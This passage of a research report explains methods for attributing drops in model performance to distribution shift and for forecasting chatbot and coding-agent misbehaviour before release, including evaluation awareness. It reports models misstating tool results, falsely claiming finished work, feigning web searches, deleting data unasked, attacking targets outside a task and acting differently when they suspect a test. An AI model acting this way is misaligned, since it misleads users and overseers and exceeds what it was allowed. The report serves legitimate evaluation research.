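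The same problem arises when an investigator compares failures on unfamiliar inputs with failures on familiar inputs of equal difficulty. Suppose a few people rate each input's difficulty, and the unfamiliar inputs are harder on average. In pairs with equal ratings, the unfamiliar input will then tend to be the harder one, so the investigator will blame unfamiliarity for some failures that difficulty caused. A remedy is to choose the pairs using one set of ratings and check them with a second, independent set.

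### Three terms for one drop

The ImageNet replication treats the distribution gap as a single quantity. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) divides it further with a method called DISDE (distribution shift decomposition). The method attributes a drop in performance between training and deployment to three kinds of shift: a larger share of hard cases that were already present in training, a changed relation between inputs and correct answers, and cases that were rare or absent in training.

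The difficulty is that the second kind only makes sense for inputs that occur in both settings. Nobody can say whether the right route past a ladder has changed if the training mazes had no ladders. Cai and colleagues therefore define a shared distribution $S$, which gives weight only to inputs that both settings contain. If $p(x)$ and $q(x)$ are the frequencies of input $x$ in training and in deployment, then

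$$s(x) \propto \frac{p(x)\,q(x)}{p(x)+q(x)}$$

Let $R_P(x)$ be the system's expected error on input $x$ in the training setting and $R_Q(x)$ its expected error on the same input in deployment. The total change in error is then the sum of three steps, from training to the shared inputs, from the old answers to the new ones, and from the shared inputs to deployment:

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[R_Q] - \mathbb{E}_P[R_P] = \bigl(\mathbb{E}_S[R_P] - \mathbb{E}_P[R_P]\bigr) + \mathbb{E}_S[R_Q - R_P] + \bigl(\mathbb{E}_Q[R_Q] - \mathbb{E}_S[R_Q]\bigr)$$

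No sample from $S$ exists, so the method approximates one by reweighting the data. The investigator pools inputs from the two settings and trains a second model, the domain classifier, to predict which setting each input came from. If the pool contains equal numbers from both, the classifier's probability that $x$ came from deployment estimates $q(x)/(p(x)+q(x)$). (Unequal numbers require a small adjustment.) Weighting each training case by this probability makes the training data resemble $S$, and weighting each deployment case by the probability that it came from training does the same for the deployment data. Inputs that the classifier confidently assigns to the correct setting receive almost no weight. The investigator then computes four average errors, two ordinary and two weighted, and subtracts each from the next.

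An invented example with Burden's maze program shows the arithmetic.

| Kind of maze | Share in training | Share in use | Share in $S$ | Failure rate, training setting | Failure rate, in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 75% | 25% | 60% | 4% | 4% |
| Large | 25% | 25% | 40% | 20% | 30% |
| With ladders | 0% | 50% | 0% | none observed | 60% |

The overall failure rate rises from 8% on held-out training mazes to 38.5% in use. On the shared distribution, it would be 10.4% with the old answers and 14.4% with the new ones. The 30.5-point rise therefore divides into terms of 2.4, 4.0 and 24.1 points. The first term is positive even though large mazes are no more common overall in use than in training, because among the familiar mazes they are now as common as small ones.

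The repair depends on which term is large. If the first is large, developers can retrain on the existing data with more weight on the hard cases. If the second is large, the old answers are misleading, so developers need fresh answers from the new setting or extra information about each case. If the third is large, they need examples of the new cases.

### From West Virginia to Maryland

Cai and colleagues tried the method on a problem where they knew the answer. They trained a model to predict from census data whether people in West Virginia had a job, and deliberately left out education. The model was right 70% of the time in West Virginia and 61% in Maryland, where people tend to be better educated.

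| Source of the drop | Percentage points | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| More of the hard cases seen in training | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| Changed relation between inputs and employment | 6.29 | 0.97 |
| Cases rare or absent in training | 1.35 | 0.68 |

The second term correctly accounted for about three quarters of the drop, because people with the same recorded characteristics were more likely to have extra schooling in Maryland, which affected their chance of having a job. Cai and colleagues then added education to the West Virginia data and trained a new model, which reached 70% accuracy in Maryland without any training data from Maryland.

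Once the data include education, the difference between the states is mostly a difference in inputs. So the split between "new inputs" and "changed answers" depends on how the investigator describes each case. A large second term may mean that the relationship between inputs and answers is different in the new setting, or only that the data leave out something that matters.

A satellite-image experiment shows how the division depends on the way the inputs are described. Cai and colleagues compared an ordinary classifier with one trained so that its internal features would look the same for old and new images. In the ordinary classifier, differences in the features accounted for 7.4 points of lost accuracy, and a changed relation between features and labels accounted for almost none. The special training reduced the loss from feature differences to 1.7 points but raised the loss from the changed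 relation to 5.3. The total drop was about the same because making the images look alike to the classifier had also hidden differences it needed.

The division between the first and third terms is less firm, and Cai and colleagues themselves call it somewhat arbitrary. When they trained an employment model only on people aged 25 or under, the third term accounted for 17.2 points of the drop on the general population, and new data on all ages raised accuracy from 66% to 73%. When young people were merely overrepresented in the training data, the third term was still the largest (5.2 points, against 2.0 for the first), but reweighting the old data was enough to raise accuracy from 69% to 80%. The decomposition is most clearly useful for separating a change in inputs from a change in answers.

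The same distinction applies when companies use language models to simulate customers. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) gives the example of a company forecasting demand for a household product. If the simulated panel contains too many young city dwellers, reweighting corrects the forecast, but if the model also exaggerates how keen they are to buy, reweighting will not fix it. The company then has to correct the answers against real customers or abandon the forecast.

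### Sharing the blame among many causes

DISDE cannot identify which input changed or which part of a process now works differently. *Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2023) divides the drop more finely using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a joint payoff among players. Here the players are the mechanisms that generate the data, such as the spread of patients' ages or the way vital signs depend on age. For every combination of mechanisms, an investigator works out how performance would change if only those mechanisms switched to their deployment versions.

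The order of the switches matters when causes reinforce each other. Suppose a change in patients' ages alone would cost 2 points of accuracy, a change in how doctors record symptoms alone would cost 3, and the two together cost 9. Age adds 2 points if it changes first and 6 if it changes second. The Shapley value is the average over all orders, so age receives 4 points and record-keeping 5:

$$\text{Attr}(A) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{Val}(A) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\bigl[\text{Val}(A,B) - \text{Val}(B)\bigr]$$

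The shares always add up to the whole change, and a mechanism that has not changed gets a share of zero. The number of combinations doubles with each extra mechanism, so ten mechanisms require 1,024 combinations. Zhang and colleagues use approximations when there are many mechanisms. They estimate performance under each combination by reweighting the training data, using classifiers to compute the weights as in DISDE.

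The method requires the investigator to know which variables cause which, because different causal diagrams can attribute the same drop to different variables. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts $Y$ from $X$ as $\phi X$. In one case, $Y$ causes $X$ and the average of $Y$ moves from $\mu_1$ to $\mu_2$. In the other, $X$ causes $Y$ and the average of $X$ moves from $\mu_1$ to $\mu_2$. The model's squared error changes by $(1-\phi)^2(\mu_2^2-\mu_1^2)$ in both cases. The change is due entirely to $Y$ in the first case and to $X$ in the second, but the investigator generally cannot tell from observed data which case holds.

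Researchers tested the approach on a model that predicts deaths in intensive care, trained on hospitals in the American Midwest and applied to hospitals in the South. They had removed some older patients from the Midwestern data to create a known cause. The model's Brier score, a measure of error in predicted probabilities, rose by 0.0366, and the method attributed 0.0108 of this, or 29.5%, to age. Adding older Midwestern patients and retraining closed 36.6% of the gap, more than retraining on the pooled data or on the 250 available Southern patients alone. The attribution had helped identify a worthwhile repair, although age was only one of several causes.

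A simpler alternative is to test the causes one after another. *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration* (2026) does this for credit-scoring models. It first tests whether a change in the composition of borrowers explains the decline, then whether a broader change in the inputs does, and attributes the rest to degradation of the model itself. This method doesn't require a causal diagram, but it counts any cause the earlier steps missed as model degradation. If causes interact, the order of the steps also affects how much of the decline is attributed to each cause.

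### Working without fresh answers

Both DISDE and the Shapley method need labels, or correct answers, for cases from the deployment. Labels can take months to arrive. For example, a bank does not know when it makes a loan whether the borrower will repay it. Several methods from 2026 therefore use only the inputs from deployment, together with older cases whose labels are known.

Amoukou, Albini and colleagues (2026), in *Entropic Projection Alignment*, reweight the old cases until they resemble the new ones. They sort each input feature, and the model's own predictions, into ten bins, and require the weighted old cases to fill the bins in the same proportions as the new cases. Many sets of weights would do this, so they choose the one that changes the old data least. Each old case $i$ then receives a weight

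$$\lambda_i \propto e^{\langle \xi,\,\Phi(x_i)\rangle}$$

where $\Phi(x_i)$ records the bins that the case falls into and $\xi$ contains one adjustable number per bin. The model's average error on the weighted cases is the estimate of its error in deployment. To find the features responsible, Amoukou and colleagues repeat the matching on small groups of features and look for the smallest group that makes the old data resemble the new almost as well as any other.

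They tested this on American census data from different states and years, with models that predict whether a person's income exceeds $50,000. When a model's average error had risen by 24 to 34 points, their estimates were off by 5.5 points on average, compared with 16 to 19 points for three other methods. They also detected 98% of the harmful shifts. For artificial shifts in a single feature, they detected 77% and raised false alarms in about 6% of harmless cases.

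These results assume that some model could do well in both settings, which inputs alone cannot confirm. Amoukou and colleagues note that if the old and new answers conflict too much, no reweighting method can give a reliable estimate. Identifying the responsible features also requires assuming that only a few of them drive the shift, since infinitely many transformations could turn the old data into the new. Amoukou and colleagues ran experiments only on tables of meaningful features, such as age and income, and not on images or text.

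Reweighting can also mislead if the inputs changed because the software recorded them wrongly. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, describe a music service that predicts which subscribers will leave. Recorded listening might fall because subscribers are listening less, which makes them more likely to leave. It might also fall because a database fault replaces some subscribers' activity with zeros, which is no evidence of whether they will leave. The recorded inputs can look the same in both cases. The database fault is a form of environment mismatch, and the right response is to repair it.

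Leest and colleagues simulated both kinds of change and compared two standard methods of estimating performance with a baseline that assumes performance is unchanged. The first method, importance weighting, treats any change as a change in the subscribers, while the second, optimal transport, treats it as a change in the records. The figures are average errors in the estimated F1 score, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1.

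| What really changed | Baseline | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subscribers' behaviour | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Faulty records | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method worked when its assumption was true but did worse than the baseline when it was false. When both changes were present, assuming no change would have worked better than using these methods.

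Leest and colleagues' own method uses the software's logs to identify faults in the records, such as which database lookups failed or how old the stored activity figures were. It then reproduces those faults in old data with known answers, reweights the data to match current subscribers on features the faults did not affect, and runs the model on the result. Running it again with one fault repaired estimates how much that repair would help. In the subscription-service experiments with missing data, the method's accuracy estimates were off by an average of 3.0 percentage points, compared with 4.9 for importance weighting and 13.5 for the baseline. It was usually the best method on the other datasets and faults too. However, Leest and colleagues introduced all the faults themselves and, in the main experiments, assumed that engineers had identified every one.

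They also followed the subscription model through twelve simulated weeks with five faults. The size of a change in the data is a poor guide to its effect on performance. In week 6, a failed lookup affected a large share of subscribers, but fixing it would have improved performance little, and a less noticeable error in payment types mattered more. In week 12, updating the outdated activity figures would have lowered the F1 score.

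The method missed the worst week, week 8, when performance collapsed and the share of subscribers who left nearly doubled. This happened even without the planted faults, and Leest and colleagues did not establish the cause. Their method assumes that subscribers with the same unaffected features behave as they did before, so it cannot detect a change in their behaviour until the outcomes are known, which took 37 days in this case.

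*TRACE* (Anjidani, Tehrani and colleagues, 2026) addresses a related situation, in which developers replace a model with one trained on newer data and want to know how performance on the original cases might change. It shows that the change cannot exceed the sum of four quantities: the gap between sample and true error for each of the two models, a measure of how differently the models behave, and a penalty for the change in inputs. The sum helps flag risky replacements, but it can be far larger than the actual change, so the four quantities are not shares of that change.

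### When the methods give no answer

The requirements differ enough to decide which method an investigator can use at all.

| Method | Data it needs | Main assumptions | Where it gives no answer or a wrong one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt test set (Recht and colleagues) | A new labelled test and results from many models | Later models had more tuning on the old test | One model only, or tuning that inflated all scores equally |
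| DISDE (Cai and colleagues) | Labelled cases from both settings | The settings share some inputs, and the measure is an average over cases | No shared inputs, or a measure such as the F1 score or the worst group's result |
| Shapley attribution (Zhang and colleagues) | Labelled cases from both settings and a causal diagram | All variables observed, mechanisms change separately, and training covers every input in use | New kinds of input, or an unknown causal order |
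| Entropic projection (Amoukou and colleagues) | Labelled old cases and unlabelled new ones | Some model could do well in both settings | Old and new answers conflict |
| Reproducing faults (Leest and colleagues) | Labelled old cases, unlabelled new ones and software logs | Similar cases still have similar outcomes | Unlogged faults, or changed behaviour among similar cases |

The most basic obstacle to dividing a drop in performance among its causes is a lack of inputs common to both settings. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) shows that when two settings cover different ranges of inputs, the usual measure of change in the relation between inputs and outputs is ill-defined and cannot be estimated from data. The paper proposes a replacement that can be estimated from finite samples.

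The problem is likely to be serious for language models, because a good classifier could probably tell most hand-written test prompts from real conversations, leaving very little in the shared distribution. Cai and colleagues' method lets an investigator compare summaries of the inputs, such as topic or length, rather than the inputs themselves. This creates more overlap, but anything affecting performance that the summary leaves out then shows up as a changed relation. For ChatGPT, Williams and colleagues instead compared simulated conversations with real ones to divide up the error in their forecasts.

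A weak domain classifier can produce a false result even when the settings overlap. *Separating Covariate Shift from Mechanism Change with Two Discriminators* (2026) trains one classifier to predict the setting from the inputs and another to predict it from the inputs and answers together. If adding the answers improves the prediction, the relation between inputs and answers has presumably changed. In the paper's main tests, this method perfectly distinguished changed relations from changed inputs. But in a case designed to defeat it, the first classifier was too simple to detect how the inputs had changed, and the answers happened to supply the missing information. The method then reported a changed relation where none existed. DISDE also depends on a domain classifier, so an investigator should check that its terms stay about the same with a more powerful classifier.

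All these methods also take the recorded answers as correct. If graders in deployment are stricter than those who scored the test, DISDE will report a drop, mostly under the second term, even if the system's outputs are as good as before. *Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts* (2025) extends the Shapley method to models that outline lesions in brain scans, separating the effect of new scanners from that of radiologists who mark lesions differently. Where graders may have changed, an investigator can also have one group regrade a random sample from both settings, without telling them which setting each case came from, and then divide up whatever drop remains.

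## How well can developers predict a language model's behaviour in use?

Dividing up a drop in performance helps explain it afterwards, but developers would rather know beforehand how a model will behave. If they forecast how often a behaviour will occur, they can also check their testing by comparing the forecast with the actual rate after release. OpenAI has tried this with ChatGPT conversations.

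### Replaying real conversations

Williams and colleagues have an unreleased model write the next reply in real conversations with its predecessor, a method they call deployment simulation. They pick the user messages at random from recent conversations. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour not yet listed. A model grader with fixed instructions then checks the replies for each listed behaviour, and the share that show it is the forecast. After release, the same grader checks real conversations with the new model for the same behaviours. The grader's mistakes can therefore affect both the forecast and the measured rate, so a close match doesn't prove that either figure is the true rate.

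The researchers used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four releases from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. Eleven of the 20 behaviours they tracked concern harmful content or harmful handling of vulnerable users. The other nine are mostly forms of dishonesty, such as misreporting what a tool returned or claiming to have finished a task. The sample excludes business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and users who do not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, so the forecasts apply only to the rest of ChatGPT's traffic.

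Each simulation covers a single reply, so it can't capture how users and a new model adapt to each other over a long conversation. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

### How the forecasts turned out

A release decision often depends on whether a behaviour will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, a test built from real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. They looked at nine kinds of forbidden content over three releases, and in 13 of the 27 cases the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of those 13 changes (92%), and the Challenging Prompts predicted 7 (54%). Over all 20 behaviours, including those the Challenging Prompts do not cover, the simulation correctly predicted the direction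 of 84% of the large changes.

The two methods disagreed on five of the 13 changes, and the simulation was right each time. Three of the five concerned extremism, where every model had passed every Challenging Prompt, so that test could not predict a change in either direction. The simulated rates for extremism were around one in 100,000, or only a few replies in samples of this size, so some of those correct predictions may have been luck. Without extremism, the simulation was right on nine of the remaining ten changes and the Challenging Prompts on seven. Across all 27 comparisons, including those with small changes, the simulation was right on 20 and the Challenging Prompts on 16.

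The method also forecasts how often a behaviour will occur. OpenAI's summary of the work, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 would typically be forecast as 15 or about 6.7. Forecasts and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This is less impressive than it looks, because some behaviours are a hundred times as common as others in every model. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 between the simulation's forecasts and the real rates, while using the previous model's rates (GPT-5.2) as the forecast gives about 0.87.

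Williams and colleagues had committed in advance to testing whether the simulation would beat that simple forecast of no change. The GPT-5.4 results did not show that it did (p = 0.66). The simulation scored better on 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was slightly worse.

| Behaviour (cases per 100,000 replies) | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
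| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Presenting as true what its own reasoning marks as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Claiming to have completed work | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Evaluation awareness stated in reasoning | 10.3 | 2.7 | 2.2 |

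The first three rows largely decided the result, because the scoring rule most heavily penalises errors on common behaviours and very large misses. The simulation correctly forecast that GPT-5.4 would misstate tool results about three times as often as its predecessor, but it lost that advantage on fabricated facts and calculator hacking. Excluding only fabricated facts would have given the simulation the better average.

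The simulation's forecast was closer than a forecast of no change for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, but for only 3 of the 9 whose rates changed less. Some of this difference is automatic, because a no-change forecast is off by exactly the factor by which the rate changes. Developers do not know beforehand which group a behaviour will fall into, so the overall result of 11 out of 20 is a fairer measure of the simulation as a forecasting method. The method is more useful for warning of large changes than for replacing the last model's rates as a forecast.

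Williams and colleagues filed their first forecasts on March 6, 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out, and revised ones on April 20, after improving the simulation. The model was in use by then, but nobody on the team had looked at the outcomes. After looking, they found two errors in the figures they were comparing the simulation with. With these corrected, the simulation beat rate forecasts based on the Challenging Prompts on six of nine kinds of content instead of eight, and the p-value rose from 0.006 to 0.047. They therefore do not treat that result as confirmation.

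### Where the errors came from

A forecast for GPT-5.4 can go wrong because conversations with the new model differ from those with the old one, or because the simulation runs the model differently from ChatGPT. Williams and colleagues separate the two with an extra measurement after release, in which GPT-5.4 continues openings from its own real conversations. Let $r(X \to Y)$ be the rate of a behaviour when model $X$ continues openings from the deployment of model $Y$, and let $r(X)$ be the real rate for model $X$. Then

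$$\frac{r(5.4)}{r(5.4 \to 5.2)} = \frac{r(5.4 \to 5.4)}{r(5.4 \to 5.2)} \times \frac{r(5.4)}{r(5.4 \to 5.4)}$$

The left side is the total forecast error. In the first ratio on the right, only the openings change, while the model and the simulated setting stay the same. The second ratio compares the same model's replies in simulation and in real use, with the same mix of openings, which isolates environment mismatch. Suppose the forecast is 10 cases per 100,000, the simulation on new openings gives 15, and the real rate is 60. The change in openings then accounts for a factor of 1.5 and the mismatch for a factor of 4, which multiply to 6. Because the factors multiply, a doubling and a halving cancel out, so a forecast can be accurate even when both errors are large.

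The first ratio includes the effect of GPT-5.2's earlier replies as well as any change in what users want. Openings from GPT-5.2's deployment often contain those replies, so the new model is continuing a conversation that it would have conducted differently. Both ratios also include sampling error, which can be large for behaviours with few cases.

For GPT-5.4, environment mismatch accounted for most of the error in the worst forecasts. Without it, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5, but the forecast for calculator hacking was off by a factor of 21. In calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. A forecast for it that assumed no change from GPT-5.2 would have been off by a factor of only about three.

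Williams and colleagues suspect that most of the mismatch arose because they generated the simulated replies with different software than ChatGPT uses, a problem they say they have since addressed. This explanation would fit a behaviour like calculator hacking, which requires a browser and may depend on details that the text of a conversation does not record. The openings, by comparison, came from the same product a few months apart. Someone who saw only the forecast and the outcome might have concluded that GPT-5.4 was receiving unfamiliar requests and trained it on more varied conversations, to little effect.

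The audit for unlisted behaviours did better on the same problem. It would have revealed calculator hacking before release if run on a simulated deployment of GPT-5.1, although Williams and colleagues established this only afterwards and for one fairly common behaviour. The audit found no new kind of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4's real conversations. Williams and colleagues conclude that no new kind has a rate above about 3 in 100,000, assuming the audit notices anything that occurs at least ten times in 700,000 conversations. A behaviour at that rate would occur about 20 times on average, so it would rarely occur fewer than ten times.

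OpenAI has since changed how it makes these forecasts. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, forecasts GPT-5.6 Sol's behaviour by comparing two simulations, in which GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 each continue openings from GPT-5.5's deployment. If the simulated setting distorts both models' rates by the same factor, the distortion cancels out, but if GPT-5.6 Sol responds to the setting differently from GPT-5.5, some distortion remains.

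OpenAI also measured environment mismatch before release by having GPT-5.5 replay its own deployment. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for forbidden content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour, where several errors were too large to be noise. The forecasts included a fall of about 30% in false claims of completed work and a rise of 40% in forbidden sexual content, from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies. OpenAI used a lenient significance threshold of 0.1 without correcting for the number of comparisons, so as many as one in ten unchanged behaviours could appear to have changed. The simulation showed no calculator hacking, which is encouraging, but an earlier version of the method had almost missed that behaviour in GPT-5.4.

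OpenAI could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had since changed the simulation too much. A developer that keeps improving a simulation will have this problem repeatedly unless it also keeps a working copy of the old version.

### Coding agents and their tools

A chat is a fairly easy case, because the opening contains most of what the model needs to reply. But a coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls that read or change files outside the conversation. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm that developers are trying to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore have a second language model generate the tools' responses.

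They tried this on about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI's own employees. A judge, also a language model, saw a real and a simulated continuation of the same task and tried to pick the real one. When the simulator had no additional information, the judge wrongly picked the simulated continuation 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would produce, when they gave the simulator the original run, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of earlier tool responses and read-only access to network services. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own tasks, its rates of misbehaviour were also roughly within the error bars of the real rates. Comparing these rates gives more direct evidence than the judge's choices, since a judge could overlook the one detail that triggers a misbehaviour.

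A later simulation predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would take seriously objectionable actions, such as deleting stored data without asking, more often than GPT-5.5. In a partial check of this forecast, OpenAI saw increases of similar size when its employees used the model.

For the next model, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results on 54,218 replayed tasks. The monitor flagged 34 of GPT-6 Astra's runs for actions of this severity, compared with 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's, a difference too large to explain by chance. Less serious flags fell from 19.5% of tasks to 13.6%, although Astra searched for login credentials more often. OpenAI cautions that its employees' tasks differ from those of outside users, so the figures are better evidence about risk inside the company than about the public release.

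### Rare harms and new uses

A replay can reveal only failures that occur on the conversation openings it contains. OpenAI says its experiments can, in practice, detect failures as rare as about one in 200,000 messages. For rarer failures, Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky conversations and correcting for this afterwards. Extrapolating from near misses is another possibility. Williams and colleagues still consider adversarial testing necessary for rare and severe harms.

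New uses are a harder problem because a larger sample doesn't help. The openings come from past use, so they contain nothing that users can do only with the new model. A new tool, a world event or the start of a school year can also change the mix of uses. People used the releases from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 for much the same purposes, and Williams and colleagues warn against taking their results as evidence that the method would still work after a sudden change in what a model can do.

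WildChat, the public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, provides some evidence on how much the age of the openings matters. Forecasts made by replaying 100,000 of these conversations with three newer models were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT conversations. In 63.9% of comparisons between two models, the old conversations correctly indicated which would misbehave more often. Outside researchers without access to a company's private data can therefore make rough forecasts, at least for OpenAI's chat models. WildChat came from ChatGPT users, and nobody has shown that it works as well for other companies' models.

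The rate of a behaviour can also drift while the same model stays in use. For the typical behaviour, the rate varied more from week to week within one deployment than from one model to the next. Some of that variation may come from changes to ChatGPT's standing instructions rather than to the conversations. Williams and colleagues sampled conversations from a long period and now think the most recent ones might have given better forecasts.

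### When a model can recognise a test

Unlike most tests, a replay of real conversations also gives the model little reason to think it is being tested. A model's recognition that it is being tested is called evaluation awareness. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, the results will overstate how well it behaves in ordinary use.

Williams and colleagues measured test awareness in three ways, all with GPT-5.2. They gave transcripts to a fresh copy of the model and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. They searched the model's written reasoning, the text it produces before answering, for statements that someone was testing its alignment. They also searched it for metagaming, which is any reasoning about how others will grade, reward or monitor the model.

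| Transcripts | Classified as a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT conversations | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated ChatGPT conversations | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.08% |
| Tests for scheming (covert pursuit of other goals) | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking (exploiting flaws in scoring) | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-bench (programming) | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |
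| AIME (competition mathematics) | 99.9% | 0% | 1.5% |

GPT-5.2 classified between 98.9% and 100% of the transcripts from each traditional test as tests. It seems to have relied mainly on obvious features of their format, such as exam-style questions. The real conversations it mistook for tests mostly involved people trying out the model or asking for help with school assignments.

The first column shows that the model can recognise a test when asked, but not that it was thinking about this while it worked. The other columns are better evidence of that, but their figures vary a great deal between tests. One test, which gives the model a chance to sabotage a safety evaluation, accounts for more than half of the scheming transcripts and nearly all of the statements behind the 26.8% figure. In 8 of the 15 scheming tests, the model never mentioned an alignment test.

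The comparison of real and simulated conversations used GPT-5.2 to continue conversations that GPT-5.2 had begun, so it does not show whether a new model would notice something odd about a conversation containing another model's replies.

Awareness is a problem when it changes behaviour. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, point to cases in which it has already influenced the results of alignment tests. In Williams and colleagues' data, a monitor rated the effect of metagaming on the model's decisions at an average of 50.5 out of 100 in the scheming tests and 0.08 in real conversations. Much of this difference arises because the averages include transcripts without any metagaming. The monitor also inferred the effect from the model's stated reasoning, and OpenAI cautions elsewhere that such judgments do not establish cause.

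Suspecting a test can make a model behave better or worse than it would in ordinary use. The UK's AI Security Institute gave GPT-6 Astra difficult simulated cybersecurity challenges in which internet access seemed to be on by accident. Astra took malicious actions against targets outside the task in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. Its reasoning often included the possibility that the environment might be simulated. If Astra attacks only when it correctly concludes that the environment is simulated, the test overstates the danger in ordinary use. The institute has not established whether this is the case, and notes that other companies' models had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before they overstepped their instructions.

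### A flawed test, a distribution shift or both?

Burden's notation can accommodate evaluation awareness if the signs of a test count as part of each input. Let $f_{\text{test}}$ be the failure rate on inputs that look like a test and $f_{\text{real}}$ the rate on inputs that do not, and suppose that every test case looks like a test, as does a share $s$ of the inputs in use. If nothing else differs, the gap between the failure rate in use and the one in the test is

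$$\Psi_{\text{deploy}} - \Psi_{\text{test}} = (1-s)\,(f_{\text{real}} - f_{\text{test}})$$

If a model fails on 1% of test-like inputs and 4% of others, and only 5% of the inputs it receives in use are test-like ($s = 5\%$), its failure rate is 1% in the test and 3.85% in use. The shift between the test and deployment distributions causes this difference.

As with the held-out maze test, whether this test is also flawed depends on what its developers claim. If they present the 1% as the rate for ordinary use, the test lacks construct validity for that claim. Few release decisions depend only on how a model behaves in test-like settings, so in most practical cases the test is flawed too.

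Whether the failure is also out-of-distribution depends on how the model was trained. The model may have learned to behave well mainly from exercises that resemble tests, and then fail to do so on requests that do not. In that case the training and deployment distributions differ, and more varied training might fix the problem. Alternatively, training may have rewarded the model for attending to how it will be graded. OpenAI reports that metagaming rose slightly during the training of both GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, with large differences between datasets, but this does not show which explanation is right, and test results alone cannot either.

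Reweighting the test cases, as DISDE does, would not solve the problem either, because the two settings have almost no inputs in common. Only 5% of real conversations look like tests, and many of those are school assignments, so comparing them with other conversations would mix the effect of looking like a test with the effect of the subject. Presenting the same task with and without the signs of a test would give stronger evidence.

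### Awareness in newer models

OpenAI treats tests in which a model engages in metagaming much like tests whose questions the model saw in training. By that standard, many results for its recent models should be read with caution. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that GPT-6 Astra stated awareness of being evaluated in 41.1% of runs at its second-highest reasoning setting and 50.6% at its highest. GPT-5.5 did so in 27.7% of runs at the second-highest setting. In one of Apollo's tests, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. But Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment either way, because of the model's evaluation awareness and because Apollo had only three days for testing.

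Models may still recognise a simulated deployment as a test. In the replayed coding tasks, Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol's in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic. The simulation may have become easier to recognise, or Astra may mention the possibility of a test more often than the mix of older models that produced the original traffic. OpenAI puts more weight on the results from its judge, another model. The judge mistook Astra's simulated runs for real ones 42.6% of the time, somewhat below the 50% expected from guessing. OpenAI also found that rates of metagaming were almost identical in the simulation and in real use.

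When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model had shown awareness, Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol, so awareness expressed in the written reasoning does not explain Astra's better result. The check cannot rule out unstated awareness, and OpenAI reports that Astra's reasoning reveals less about its misbehaviour than its predecessor's did. Using the same monitor to measure awareness in Astra's real coding traffic would show how much of the 9.6% comes from the simulation and how much from the model.

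## What should an investigator check, and in what order?

When a failure is more common in use than the test suggested, the cause may lie in the software around the model, the scoring, chance, a different mix of tasks or a gap in training. The order of the checks matters because most depend on earlier ones. Failure rates in testing and in use are comparable only if the same system ran in both settings and was graded by the same standard. Looking for a change in the mix of tasks makes sense only if the gap between the rates is too large to be explained by chance. The last checks, which involve training, are also the most expensive.

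| Check | What the possible results rule out |
|---|---|
| 1. Replay real conversations in the test environment | A similar failure rate rules out environment mismatch as the main cause. A much lower rate points to it. |
| 2. Regrade the outputs saved from the test | A similar count rules out a scoring fault. A much higher count means that the test misreported what it saw. |
| 3. Compare the rate in use with the test's uncertainty | A rate far outside the interval rules out chance. A rate inside it gives no reason to look for a change. |
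| 4. Reweight the test to the mix of tasks in use | A shortfall rules out the measured change in mix as the whole explanation. A match makes a further cause unnecessary. |
| 5. Compare the failing inputs with the training data | Plenty of similar training examples make unfamiliarity unlikely. A lack of them leaves it possible. |
| 6. Change one suspected cause and measure again | No improvement counts against that cause. |

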